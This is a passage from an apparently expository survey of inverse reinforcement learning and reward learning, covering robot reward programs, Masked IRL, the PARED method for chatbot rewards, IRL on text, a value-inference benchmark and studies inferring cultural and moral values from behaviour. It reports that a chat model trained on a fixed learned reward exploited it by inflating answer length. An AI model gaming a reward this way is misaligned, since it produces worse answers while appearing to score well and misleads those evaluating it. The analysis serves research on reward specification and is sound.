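GRACE's rewards nevertheless separated expert states from the others perfectly on test data. This check is too easy when the failures are crude, as with Robometer's scores for drawers. An untrained agent rarely comes close to succeeding, so the examples contain few near misses. On the level with two balls, some of GRACE's programs rewarded picking up and dropping both balls, wherever they landed. Sapora and colleagues say that adding a relevant failure fixes such errors, but a person or the trained agent has to produce that failure first.

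The demonstrations did correct the language model on some points. One early program counted the agent as successful when it stood next to its target, and a later version also required it to face the target. However, both versions received the target in words, such as "the red ball", and looked up the object and colour, so the instruction already specified which object mattered.

### Timers and unnamed variables

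For phone tasks, Sapora and colleagues used recordings of people operating Android's Clock app, with 12 demonstrations of setting a timer. The examples of failure came from other apps, such as the calculator. The reward program GRACE wrote gives 0.2 for opening the timer tab, up to 0.7 more for entering the right digits from left to right, and 100 for a complete match.

A program that only recognised the Clock app would already have rejected many of the failures. The rule about digits probably comes more from what the language model had already learned about timers than from the 12 demonstrations. The program also reads labels such as "Timer" and "Pause", which the app's designers wrote. It gives the full reward of 100 even if nobody has started the timer.

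The language model had much less information about simulated walking and hopping robots from MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The published reward for a one-legged hopper refers to its inputs only by number. The model wrote such rewards using statistics on how each input differed between the expert and the learner. Controllers trained on GPT-4o's rewards scored 2,143 on the hopper, compared with 2,056 for GAIL with 200 demonstrations and 2,212 for the true reward. On the humanoid, GRACE scored 5,809 and GAIL 6,521. Sapora and colleagues suspect that a language model struggles to reason about such long lists of numbers.

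The hopper result is evidence that these systems don't depend entirely on meaningful names. But without names, a reader learns little about the task from the program. One comment describes a bonus when feature 0 is negative, but the formula next to it adds twice the feature's value, which lowers the reward. Together, the program's rules reward keeping feature 0 at zero. The reward function is readable, as Sapora and colleagues intended, but a reader who trusted the comment would misunderstand it.

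### Masked IRL: instructions that rule out variables

In *Masked IRL*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) return to the robot that carries a cup past a laptop. A person guides the arm and gives an instruction, such as "Stay away from the laptop". The reward is a neural network that receives the instruction and 19 numbers that give the gripper's position and orientation, the positions of the person and the laptop, and the height of the table.

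GPT-4o reads the instruction and marks each number as relevant (m = 1) or irrelevant (m = 0). The training then minimises

J = L_IRL + λ Σ (1 − mⱼ) |r(s⁽ʲ⁾) − r(s)|

where L_IRL is the usual maximum entropy loss, the sum runs over the variables in every demonstrated state, and s⁽ʲ⁾ is the state with random noise added to variable j. Suppose GPT-4o marks one coordinate of the person's position as irrelevant. If the noise changes the reward from 2.0 to 2.4, the loss rises by 0.4λ, so the network learns to ignore that coordinate. Relevant variables incur no penalty.

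An instruction like this can resolve ambiguity in the recordings. In the school example, the drivers' choices established only that 4t + h = 2, where t is the penalty for a left turn and h is the penalty for passing the school. If the drivers also said "avoid the school", the language model could mask left turns, which would push t towards 0 and h towards 2, the correct values. If it masked the school by mistake, the same data would give an incorrect left-turn penalty of 0.5.

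In simulation, Hwang and colleagues defined people's preferences with five features, including the distance to the laptop and the angle of the mug. Each feature could be wanted, unwanted or irrelevant, which gives 242 possible preferences. They measured how often the learned reward was higher for the better of two movements. A network that received the instruction but no mask needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations, on average, to do as well as Masked IRL.

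When the instructions were clear, GPT-4o marked every relevant variable, but about a fifth of the variables it marked were irrelevant. The researchers also tried setting the masked variables to zero, which worked poorly with GPT-4o's masks. The penalty tolerated mask errors better, because the network can still use a wrongly masked variable if the demonstrations strongly support it.

Two experts then gave 1,200 demonstrations on a physical arm. The movements that the learned reward selected fell short of the best available ones, but the shortfall was 44.8% smaller with GPT-4o's masks than with the unmasked network, and 59.4% smaller with perfect masks.

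Some instructions are vague, such as "Stay away". Hwang and colleagues had GPT-5 compare the demonstration with the shortest path to work out what the person was avoiding. In a test where only one of three objects mattered, its answers included the correct instruction 76.4% of the time. The researchers trained on the most accurate of five rounds of answers, so the rewards learned from vague instructions probably look somewhat better than they would in practice.

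Masked IRL can only remove variables from the 19 that the researchers chose. In the prompt, they also advise the language model to use horizontal distance for bulky objects, such as a person, and explain how to find the entry in the orientation data that shows whether the cup is upright. A clear instruction also names the relevant feature. In this system, then, the person giving the instruction supplies the feature in words, and the language model translates it into the robot's variables.

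### Prior knowledge as specification

These systems reduce how much engineers have to specify by hand. ELEMENTAL used the same general prompt for all nine tasks, and nobody had to list the features of good running or of an open cabinet. A language model can also propose a long list of features with little harm, because IRL can give the useless ones weights near zero. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, describes other methods that reduce this work, including one that writes reward programs from video demonstrations and another that refines them without retraining the robot each time.

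However, much of the specification has moved to other steps. In their survey of robot rewards, Zhang and colleagues include ELEMENTAL among methods that shift the difficulty to breaking down the task, designing features and obtaining reliable state variables. If those variables omit something important, the program can compute its reward exactly and still reward the wrong behaviour. *Beyond Pixels* (2026) adds that reward-writing methods usually assume information that a simulator provides but a real robot lacks. Its method, FLORA, instead learns short reward formulas from movement in video and a small set of demonstrations. FLORA doesn't need the simulator's variables, but its designers still chose movement as the input.

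A language model's prior knowledge counts as specification for some purposes but not others. It doesn't count for an engineer who wants to save time, because nobody wrote it down for the task. But it should count when the aim is to find out whether IRL discovered what matters from behaviour, because the knowledge was there before the fitting began and narrowed the possible rewards just as a feature list would. It is also harder to inspect than a list, since researchers can see the features the model writes but not the ones it leaves out.

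This knowledge may still be better than a short list by a few engineers, because it draws on what many people have written. None of the three studies tests this directly. The simulated tasks came with known rewards, the researchers chose the Android tasks, and the experts who guided the arm for Hwang and colleagues followed assigned preferences. A direct test would record people whose concerns the researchers did not know, then check whether the learned reward predicted those people's choices in new situations.

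The language model's prior knowledge could hide a concern that a person demonstrates but doesn't state. Suppose someone says "Stay away from the laptop" but also steers a hot cup away from a person sitting nearby, without thinking to mention it. GPT-4o would probably mark the person's position as irrelevant to the instruction, and the penalty would train the reward not to depend on it.

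## Rewards for language model responses: eight named features and learned representations

GPT-4o helped ELEMENTAL and Masked IRL by working out which of a robot's variables mattered. A chatbot's answer comes with no such variables, because no sensor measures whether a paragraph is helpful. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, had a language model read each answer and score it, and used the scores as reward features. Their method, PARED, learns from example answers how much each feature should count. It has eight features:

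- helpfulness, a score from 1 to 10 that Google's Gemma 3 27B model gives the answer
- harmlessness, a second score from the same model
- the shares of the answer that belong to each of five topics, which a statistical method finds by grouping words that tend to occur together
- length in tokens, which are words or parts of words

The researchers wrote the rules for both scores. Under the helpfulness rules, a refusal gets at most 2 points, even if the request is dangerous. Under the harmlessness rules, a clear refusal of a dangerous request gets 9 or 10. Such a refusal therefore counts as safe but unhelpful, and the learned reward determines how good that combination is.

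Despite the paper's title, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, not a human, wrote the demonstrations. It answered 2,000 prompts twice, once as if for an adult and once as if for a child of about 9 to 13. The researchers told it to optimise helpfulness and safety, and gave the reward function a measure of each as its first two features. Nobody knew exactly what the Pittsburgh taxi drivers cared about, but here the researchers chose the goals themselves, so PARED's success can't show that IRL discovers considerations nobody named.

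The instructions for the child audience also included requests for simple language and for advice to talk to a trusted adult. Neither has its own feature, although the topic shares may reflect some of the vocabulary.

### From eight features to a reward

PARED fits a discriminator, a formula that estimates the probability that an answer is a demonstration and not one of the model's own:

D(z) = σ(w · P₂(z) + b)

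Here z stands for the eight features, b is a constant, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. P₂(z) lists the eight features, their squares, and the 28 products of two different features, 44 terms in all. The squares let the reward favour a medium length over both extremes. The products let one feature's effect on the reward depend on another, so length might count for more in a harmless answer. Each audience has its own weights w.

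The reward is the logarithm of D. If the weighted sum is 2, D is 0.88 and the reward is −0.13. If the sum is −2, D is 0.12 and the reward is −2.13.

The discriminator can do no better than guessing if and only if the model's answers and the demonstrations have the same average for each of the 44 terms. This is Abbeel and Ng's matching condition, extended to squares and products, and it has the same limitation that the reward depends only on what the features measure. For example, if Gemma doesn't detect that a citation is invented, the reward can't penalise it.

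Training resembles the adversarial IRL that Zhao and Liang used in Shanghai:

1. The model answers some of the training prompts.
2. PARED refits the discriminator. Half the weight goes to the original data, and half to the model's recent answers and the matching demonstrations.
3. Each new answer gets a reward from the refitted discriminator.
4. The method adjusts the model to make answers with a high reward more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

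Refitting the discriminator matters because a feature that distinguishes the demonstrations from the model's responses at the start may no longer do so as the model improves. A discriminator fitted only at the start would keep rewarding that feature.

### What the fitted reward added

Wiliński and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, and compared the trained versions with the original on 400 new prompts for each audience. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash judged each pair of answers twice, once in each order, and the researchers left out pairs on which the two verdicts differed. The table shows how often the trained model won after training on 4,000 demonstrations. Fine-tuning means training the model to reproduce the demonstrations token by token.

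| Training method | Starting from the original model | Starting from the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 79.0% | – |
| Preference optimisation | 46.9% | 82.0% |
| Average of the two scores | 72.4% | 73.8% |
| PARED | 72.1% | 85.8% |

Fine-tuning, which learns no explicit reward, achieves most of the gain. PARED adds 6.8 percentage points when it starts from the fine-tuned model. Preference optimisation, which treats each demonstration as better than an answer from the original model, adds 3.0 points. All these figures come from comparisons with the original model, so they do not directly measure how often PARED would beat preference optimisation. The two methods' uncertainty ranges also overlap slightly.

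The third row is close to a test of what the demonstrations contribute once people have chosen the features. It uses Gemma's helpfulness and harmlessness scores with equal weights and no fitting. It does as well as PARED when starting from the original model, but when starting from the fine-tuned model it falls 12 points short and undoes some of the benefit of fine-tuning. Wiliński and colleagues conclude that it helps to learn how the features characterise good answers instead of just maximising the scores. However, PARED also has six more features, so the difference isn't due to the fitted weights alone.

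The advantage disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment with Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google. After fine-tuning, PARED won 61.8% of comparisons and the plain average won 75.9%. Whether learned weights beat equal ones seems to depend on the model, but results from two models are not enough to explain why.

PARED's improvement over fine-tuning alone is more consistent. With only 500 demonstrations, it raised Qwen's win rate from 57.9% to 65.5%. With a different set of prompts and demonstrations from another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, the rate rose from 56.1% to 66.6%. Gemma's win rate rose from 50.1% to 61.8%.

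But it is less clear that PARED improves answers for the intended reason. If it did, its answers should become more like the demonstrations on the eight features. With Qwen, this happened when training started from the original model: a measure of the distance between the two sets of answers fell from 0.065 to 0.020. But when training started from the fine-tuned model, which produced the version with the highest win rate, the distance rose from 0.0075 to 0.0236. Wiliński and colleagues acknowledge that more favourable judgements do not establish closer matching, and that some of the gain may come from the judge's bias towards a certain style or length.

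The judge's instructions also cover helpfulness and safety for the audience, as well as clarity. Helpfulness and safety therefore appear in the demonstrator's instructions, the features and the test. As with Motional's scores for safety and comfort, such a test is unlikely to reveal a consideration that all three omit. For instance, none of them covers whether a child who keeps asking about weapons might be in danger.

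### Recognising the author

A learned reward can also be used to improve a language model's answers without training the model, by picking the best of several. Wiliński and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B write 16 answers to each prompt, picked the one with the highest reward, and compared it with another chosen at random from the rest. The highest-reward answer won 58.2% of the time. For adults it won 54.1% of the time, which could be due to chance.

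This result is modest for a discriminator that seemed accurate. Given a demonstration and an answer from GPT-OSS-20B, it scored the demonstration higher 83% of the time for adults and 91% for children. The researchers think the 16 answers were probably too similar for the choice among them to make much difference.

Another test suggests a second reason. GPT-5.1 wrote both sets of answers, one with the demonstrator's instructions and one without. The discriminator's accuracy over both audiences together was 68%, compared with 88% when GPT-OSS-20B wrote the alternatives. Much of what the discriminator had learned may therefore have been how GPT-5.1 differs from GPT-OSS-20B, which is of little use for choosing among 16 answers by GPT-OSS-20B.

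### A shortcut through length

Because PARED's features have names, the researchers could see a problem in the weights. When they fitted the discriminator once and kept it fixed, the weights for adults included +2.57 for length and +2.75 for its square, with length measured in units of 2,048 tokens. If an answer grows from 574 tokens to 1,480 and nothing else about it changes, these two terms raise the weighted sum by 2.4, leaving aside the products with other features. That multiplies the odds that the answer is a demonstration by about ten.

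The fine-tuned model did this. During training with the fixed reward, its average answer grew from 574 tokens to 1,480, although the demonstrations averaged only 532. By the end, the discriminator scored a demonstration above one of the model's answers only 8% of the time, even though it was trained to score demonstrations higher. With refitting, the average length rose only to 648 tokens, because the discriminator soon treated excessive length as a sign that the model had written the answer.

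The researchers also tried leaving length out of the feature list. The table shows win rates against the original Qwen model.

| Features and starting point | Fixed reward | Refitted reward |
|---|---|---|
| With length, original model | 67.0% | 72.1% |
| With length, fine-tuned model | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| Without length, original model | 83.2% | 84.6% |
| Without length, fine-tuned model | 83.7% | 84.6% |

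Without the length feature, refitting hardly matters, and even the fixed reward does nearly as well as the best version with length. The judge assessed the versions with and without length in separate batches, so small differences between the table's two halves mean little, but the gap between 58.1% and 83.7% is large. Deleting one feature by hand can apparently prevent most of the damage that refitting repairs.

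The length feature could be deleted because it is on the list and people already suspect it. PARED mentions another recent method, VARL, in which a discriminator that read whole stories also exploited length and made training unstable. Training was more stable with summarised features. A network that reads raw text has no length weight for an engineer to inspect or delete.

### Reward models without named features

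Most reward models for chatbots work without a list like PARED's. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, explain that they use embeddings, lists of numbers that a pretrained language model computes from a prompt x and an answer y. In the simplest case the reward is

r(x, y) = w · φ(x, y)

This is the same weighted sum that Ziebart and colleagues fitted to taxi routes, but φ is now an embedding instead of a list of turns and road types. Nobody chose what each number in it stands for. As with Robometer, the features come from pretraining, and the reward data only determine how to use them. Engineers can also keep training the network that computes the embedding, which changes the features to fit the reward data.

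The data are usually comparisons. A person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, and the Bradley–Terry model turns the choice into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

Training adjusts the reward to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Sun and van der Schaar count this as IRL because it infers a goal from human behaviour, though the behaviour is a choice between given answers rather than a demonstration. Researchers collect comparisons mainly because writing an ideal answer is slow and demanding, while most people can say which of two answers they prefer.

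### How comparisons differ from demonstrations

A demonstration shows one good answer, so the worse alternatives must come from another source. PARED uses the model's own answers, so its discriminator could partly succeed by recognising who wrote each answer. In a comparison, the person has seen and rejected the alternative, and both answers can come from the same model.

Comparisons can therefore separate features that demonstrations confuse. If the answers people choose are both more accurate and longer, the choices don't show whether people care about accuracy or length, as with the left turns and the school. A comparison between two equally accurate answers of different lengths can settle this, but someone has to collect it. Sun and van der Schaar describe methods that pick the pairs expected to reveal the most about the weights w. These methods only measure uncertainty within the embedding,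 so they can't select pairs to test a feature that the embedding lacks.

Comparisons cover only the answers that people see. If a user's request is ambiguous and neither answer includes a clarifying question, the comparison can't show that people would have preferred one, whereas a demonstrator could have written such a question. Comparisons also show only which answer is better, not how good either one is. Picking the less dangerous of two dangerous answers produces the same kind of record as picking the better of two good ones.

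High accuracy on new comparisons doesn't rule out a shortcut either, if the new comparisons come from the same source as the old ones. If the better answer is also the longer one in 90% of pairs, a reward that only counts words is right 90% of the time. To detect this shortcut, researchers need pairs in which the better answer is shorter.

### Applying IRL to text directly

IRL can also learn from the texts themselves, without comparisons. In *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024) treat writing as a sequence of decisions. The state s is the text so far, the action a is the next token, and the next state s′ is the text with that token added. Ordinary fine-tuning copies each decision separately, much as behavioural cloning copied the moves of taxis. One bad token can lead to a text unlike any in the training data, where further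 mistakes are more likely. Sun and van der Schaar cite a result that the number of mistakes can grow with the square of the text's length.

The IRL method of Wulfmeier and colleagues at Google DeepMind minimises

−log π(a | s) + λ [log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ v(s′)]²

averaged over the example texts. The first term is ordinary fine-tuning. The square brackets contain the learned reward, up to a scale factor, and v(s) is the value of having written the text so far. The reward has the same form as the formula for every reward that fits a given policy, in which the values can be almost anything. Here the squared term restricts the choice by penalising large rewards. With λ at zero, only fine-tuning remains.

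On summarization, translation and school mathematics, the method performed about as well as fine-tuning or slightly better, and its answers were more varied. The researchers had no true reward to compare with the learned one, so they measured the correlation between its ranking of the model's answers and the rankings given by standard measures of quality. A correlation of 1 would mean the order was the same, and 0 would mean the rankings were unrelated.

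| Task | Measure of quality | Correlation with IRL reward | Correlation with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Shared words with a reference summary | 0.64 | −0.05 |
| Translation | Shared phrases with a reference translation | 0.43 | −0.05 |
| Mathematics | Correct final answer | 0.17 | −0.02 |

IRL extracted something that fine-tuning did not. But the learned reward correlates more strongly with the two measures of how closely an answer's wording resembles a reference, and IRL trained on such references. It correlates only weakly with correctness, the one measure that does not depend on wording. Wulfmeier and colleagues suggest that this correlation is weak because correctness depends only on the final number, while the reward covers every step before it. The models were small by current standards, so larger ones might learn more about correctness.

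### Recovering a known reward

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (*Insights from the Inverse*, 2024) tested whether IRL can recover a reward that researchers already know. They trained two small language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic language, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They treated the trained models' non-toxic texts as demonstrations and the untrained models' toxic texts as bad examples. They used IRL to fit a reward to these texts, in the form of a weighted sum of the numbers in a language model's hidden layers.

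Of 500 test sentences, half of them toxic, the recovered reward classified 84.2% correctly for the smaller model and 88.5% for the larger. Training the smaller model with the recovered reward cut its rate of toxic output, on prompts that tend to provoke toxic replies, from 12.4% to 6.2%, compared with 6.7% for the original reward. The larger model's rate barely changed with either reward.

The test favoured IRL because the researchers had sorted the examples by toxicity before fitting, so the contrast between good and bad examples already specified what the reward should depend on. The recovered reward fell when toxic words were added to a sentence and rose when they were removed, but a score based on a simple list of rude words would change in much the same way. The study doesn't show whether the reward would also be low for a polite threat.

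Joselowitz and colleagues also found many different rewards that fit the data about equally well. They saved the reward after each of 60 rounds of training. Among those with high accuracy, some gave large penalties to toxic sentences and others gave large bonuses to harmless ones. The researchers consider this variety a strength because it might reflect the variety of human preferences and would let a developer choose among the rewards. But all 60 rewards were learned from the same texts, written by the same model, so their variety shows that the same data can fit many rewards and isn't evidence of differences between people.

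They describe the weights as a way to see what a model promotes or suppresses. This would be true of named features, such as PARED's, but a number in a hidden layer usually has no agreed meaning, so a reader can learn little from a large weight on it without further research.

### A value or the style that came with it

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test for this kind of ambiguity. In its example, a patient always picks doctors who take time to explain the options, and all these doctors happen to be in family medicine. An assistant could conclude that the patient wants to make informed decisions, or that the patient likes family doctors. These conclusions lead to different recommendations when the patient needs a specialist.

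In the test, a language model reads 5, 20 or 40 choices by an imaginary user. The user always prefers an option that combines one value with one surface feature, such as avoiding harm in formal language, over an option that combines another value with the opposite feature, such as justice in informal language. The researchers then swap the surface features, so that the option that avoids harm is now informal, and the model has to predict the user's choice. The values come from two established lists in ethics and psychology, and people confirmed that the surface features seemed shallower than the values.

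Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta answered about 105,000 such questions. They chose the option with the user's previous value only 30% of the time, and no model reached 50%. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones from the same family. The number of examples made almost no difference, which makes sense because each additional example repeats the same coincidence.

The thirty percent figure reflects which explanation the models favour when the examples fit both perfectly, a tendency that acts much like a regulariser. It is not an error rate in the usual sense, because no answer is wrong on the evidence given. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that values do not always guide people's choices and that a perfect confound is a worst case. In real records the two explanations would sometimes predict different choices, and the models might then learn which one matters.

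The researchers also didn't measure how often people would choose the value after reading the same examples. In their main check on people, they told participants the user's value, and participants picked the matching option 91% of the time. A person who had to infer the value from the examples might also have noticed the formal language first.

The benchmark is indirect evidence about reward models. It tests chat models that read a few examples, whereas a reward model is trained on many thousands of comparisons. The models it tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better. But reward models often start from pretrained networks of the same kind. If such a network represents formality more prominently than harm avoidance, training on data in which the two coincide could well make the reward depend mostly on formality.

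Ashkinaze and colleagues then removed the ambiguity by telling the models to follow the user's underlying value, not surface preferences. In these follow-up experiments, the share of choices that followed the value rose only from 30% to 33%. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 25%, apparently because their reasoning often mentioned the surface features. The models did much better when the researchers told them which values the options represented. They could match an option to a named value, but they seldom inferred the value from the user's choices.

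## Inferring moral and cultural values from behaviour

Two research groups have used IRL to infer values from choices, which the chat models in the *Deep Value Benchmark* seldom managed to do. One group, at the University of Washington, fitted rewards to how generously people played a cooking game. The other, at the Universidad Rey Juan Carlos in Madrid, studied values such as sustainability in route choice. An algorithm could learn from such behaviour either what a value consists of or only how much weight a predefined value carries.

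### Sharing onions in a cooking game

Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, argue that an AI system should observe the community it works in and learn its values, much as a child does. They had 300 adults in the United States, who identified as White (190) or Latino (110), play a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two chefs work in separate halves of a kitchen and earn 10 points for each onion soup they deliver. The left chef's onions are close to the stove, while the right chef has to walk much further. The left chef can help by putting an onion on a bridge between the two halves, but this takes time.

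Each participant played three 60-second rounds, first on the left, then the right, then the left again. They did not know that a program controlled the other chef. When the program played on the right, it called for help every time it passed the bridge empty-handed. In the second round, it gave onions to a randomly chosen half of the participants and none to the rest.

The researchers measured altruism as the number of onions shared per soup delivered. In the first round, Latino participants averaged 0.24 and White participants 0.14 (p < 0.001). Sharing varied much more within the groups than between them (standard deviations 0.28 and 0.21), and the published test statistic implies that group membership accounts for only about 4% of the variation. In the third round, the difference between the groups was no longer significant. Women made up 78% of the White participants and 52% of the Latino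 ones, and Oliveira and colleagues note that gender and political leaning also influenced behaviour. IRL fits a group's average behaviour, whatever combination of culture, gender and politics produced it.

To learn the rewards, the researchers used the deep maximum entropy method that the Oxford group had developed. They cut the first-round recordings into 2,958 short traces, each running from the moment a participant picked up an onion to the moment they put it in their own pot or on the bridge. Only 476 ended on the bridge. The reward function was a small neural network that received 18 numbers:

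- the chef's position relative to the onion store, the bridge and the stove (six numbers)
- the direction the chef faces (four)
- the chef's place on the shortest path to the stove while carrying an onion (four)
- whether there is an onion on the bridge, whether there are onions in the pot, whether the chef has an onion, and whether the other chef has one (four)

Oliveira and colleagues chose these features by judgement and adjusted them based on training results. They fitted one reward to each group. For comparison, they also fitted one to the traces that ended in sharing and another to those that did not. On a scale where onions in one's own pot are worth 1, the other chef having an onion is worth 0.27 in the Latino group's reward and 0.08 in the White group's. It is worth 1 in the reward fitted to traces that ended in sharing and 0 in the reward fitted to the rest.

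IRL therefore learned how much one feature counts, and the researchers decided that this feature represents altruism. The numbers give the value of the other chef's onion relative to the value of one's own soup, so they do not mean that Latino participants care three times as much about others. Participants were paid the same however many soups they delivered, so anyone who did not care about the score would look generous on this scale. Oliveira and colleagues accept that the lack of a financial incentive may have increased the difference between the groups.

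An earlier version of the study, *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (2023), had "Implicit Learning of Human Value Systems" in its subtitle. The published subtitle has "altruistic cultural values" instead, which is closer to what the experiment measured.

### New kitchens and a donation game

The researchers tested both groups' rewards in six new kitchens, where sharing was quicker than cooking in some and slower in others. In all six, the Latino reward favoured sharing more strongly than the White reward, so the difference between the rewards does not depend on the original floor plan. But the participants had played only in the original kitchen, so nobody knows whether people would share at the predicted rates in the others.

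A second test replaced onions with money. At every step, an AI agent either kept its savings or donated one unit to a poorer agent. Both agents had unpredictable expenses and occasional income, and the richer one received more income. The Latino reward led to more donations than the White one. In *AI can pick up cultural values by mimicking how kids learn*, the university's Institute for Learning & Brain Sciences (I-LABS) announced that the AI "was able to apply that value to a novel scenario".

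Oliveira and colleagues translated the onion features into money features by hand; the AI did not learn this step. They turned "other agent has onion" into "other agent has the resource" and "onions in pot" into "I have the resource". They then carried over the learned numbers and added a penalty of 1 for running out of money. "Agent has onion" might seem a more literal match for "I have the resource", and using it could have led to different numbers.

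This translation made the result almost inevitable, because a larger number leads to more donations whatever it originally stood for. Suppose that a donation would keep the other agent from running out of money for one step, but has probability p of later causing the donor to run out for one step. With the Latino number, the donor gains 0.27 and risks losing 2 (the 1 point for having money plus the penalty of 1), so donating is worthwhile if p is below 13.5%. With the White number, the limit is 4%.

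A real test would compare the AI's donations with those of Latino and White participants in the same game, which Oliveira and colleagues propose for future work. They also give a reason to doubt that the donations would match. Maasai men in East Africa played a standard trust game differently when the experimenter described it in terms of a local tradition of giving. The meaning of a gift can change even when the resources and moves stay the same, and none of the 18 numbers represents that meaning.

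The reward also leaves out reciprocity, which appears in the study's data. Participants who had received onions in the second round roughly doubled their sharing between the first round and the third, while the other participants' sharing hardly changed. No feature records whether the other chef has helped before, so the reward could not have represented returning a favour even if the researchers had also trained on the third round.

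### Simulated drivers and firefighters

*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) separates what a value consists of from how much it counts. Each value has a grounding, which is a reward function that measures how well each action fits the value. A person's value system is a weighted sum of these rewards, in which everyone shares the groundings but each person has their own weights. In the paper's example, a driver gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability. A route through the city scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and a motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. The totals are −5.6 and −5.4, so the driver takes the motorway even though it is slower. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues warn that such weights depend on the units. If they measured fuel in units half as large,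 the sustainability scores would double, and the same driver's weight for efficiency would be four times the weight for sustainability instead of twice.

The method starts from a list of named values and learns each grounding from comparisons. For each pair of trajectories, the training data give the exact probability, under the Bradley–Terry model, that the first fits the value better. A probability of 0.73 means that the first trajectory scores 1 point more than the second, so every answer gives the exact difference in true score. In the experiments, a program supplied these answers. People could hardly be so precise, and the researchers suggest ratings on a simple scale as an approximation.

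The first experiment uses a road network adapted from the one Zhao and Liang studied in Shanghai, with simulated drivers in place of taxis. The researchers defined sustainability as low fuel consumption, efficiency as short travel time, and comfort as a cost that is higher on faster roads. The learning algorithm received these three quantities as inputs, so it only had to find out which of them each set of comparisons depended on. It ranked every test pair correctly. But the researchers had already decided that sustainability means low fuel consumption, so the algorithm could not learn a concept of sustainability that included noise in residential streets or the option of not making the trip.

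The second experiment is a harder test of whether an algorithm can learn what a value consists of. A simulated firefighter in a burning tower block acts on the values of professionalism (following good practice) and proximity (saving lives at all costs). Evacuating the occupants fits proximity well, but it may fit professionalism poorly if the fire is intense and the firefighter knows little about the building. A neural network took such conditions and the chosen action as inputs. From 10,000 comparisons for each value, it learned how the conditions combine and ranked about 99% of test pairs correctly.

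In this experiment, the network learned the rule for what counts as professional without being given it. But the conditions were as favourable as in the Oxford group's coloured grids, because the inputs contained everything the rule depended on and a program applied the rule without error. The network also learned from comparisons labelled with the name of the value, not from anyone's behaviour. The framework uses IRL only at the next stage, to fit the weights.

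### Perfect imitation with the wrong weights

For that stage, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues created agents with known weights and tested whether IRL could recover them. They gave the algorithm each agent's complete policy instead of a sample of trajectories, which is equivalent to unlimited demonstrations. For the firefighters, the learned weights were within about 0.002 of the true ones. For the drivers, the algorithm reproduced the routes perfectly but often got the weights wrong. The table shows five of the ten drivers, with weights listed in the order sustainability, comfort, efficiency. The last column shows how often the learned reward ranked random pairs of trajectories correctly.

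| True weights | Learned weights | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.15, 0.41, 0.45 | 95.0% |
| 0, 0.67, 0.33 | 0.13, 0.70, 0.18 | 98.3% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.54, 0.32, 0.14 | 97.8% |
| 0.33, 0, 0.67 | 0.41, 0.02, 0.57 | 98.1% |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.01, 0.98, 0.01 | 99.8% |

The first driver does not care about sustainability at all, yet the learned reward gives it a weight of 0.15. The researchers explain that fuel consumption and travel time tend to be low on the same roads, so different weights can produce the same routes. The example of the school and the left turns had the same problem, but here the values have moral names.

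The error would show if saving time no longer meant saving fuel. Suppose that a new road saves the first driver 0.1 units of time, uses 0.4 more units of fuel, and is equally comfortable. Taking it increases the driver's reward by 0.067 under the true weights but reduces it by about 0.015 under the learned weights. The learned reward therefore predicts that the driver will stay on the slower road to save fuel. Someone who read the learned weights as a description of the driver's morals would also wrongly conclude that the driver cares about saving fuel.

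### Groups of people with different weights

Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025) also worked with real choices in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, using data on how people choose between train journeys. Their algorithm learns one grounding for everybody, sorts people into groups, and fits a set of weights to each group. It is designed to represent each person's choices accurately while keeping the groups distinct. Because the data are choices between alternatives rather than sequences of actions, the method is closer to training chatbot reward models on comparisons than to IRL from demonstrations.

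The researchers examined whether the learned weights reflect people's stated intentions, such as travelling for business or for shopping. A match would be evidence that the weights capture something real about the trip, but the purpose of a trip is not a value. A passenger whose values haven't changed may pay extra for a fast train to a meeting on Friday and take a slow, cheap one to the shops on Saturday.

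In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) extend the grouping to sequences of decisions, again in artificial environments. They ask for comparisons because they consider it risky to learn values from recorded behaviour alone. A reward learned this way may distinguish the best behaviour from everything else without ranking the rest. For example, a driver who always takes the motorway does not reveal which of two side roads they would prefer if the motorway closed.

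These papers assume that people in a society largely agree on what each value means and differ mainly in the weights they give them. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold in multicultural societies. Fairness, for instance, can mean a balance of give and take or an equal division of work. The onion game relies on a similar assumption, since the same feature stands for altruism in both groups. If one group considered unrequested help generous and the other considered it intrusive, this disagreement would appear in the fitted weights only as a difference in how much altruism counts.

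### The case for learning values from behaviour

Stuart Russell, who introduced IRL to machine learning with Andrew Ng, is the best-known advocate of using behaviour to learn human values. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), he proposes that machines should aim to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain about what those preferences are, and treat human behaviour as the ultimate source of information about them. This uncertainty gives a machine a reason to ask questions and accept correction.

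Records of behaviour are plentiful, and Steinhardt and Evans point out in a post on the AI Alignment Forum that any of them could serve as data for IRL, including Facebook's logs, YouTube videos, history books and literature. The onion game gives this argument some support, because one minute of play per person was enough to reveal a difference between the groups. However, the game's software recorded every position and move, and the researchers knew the rules of the kitchen exactly.

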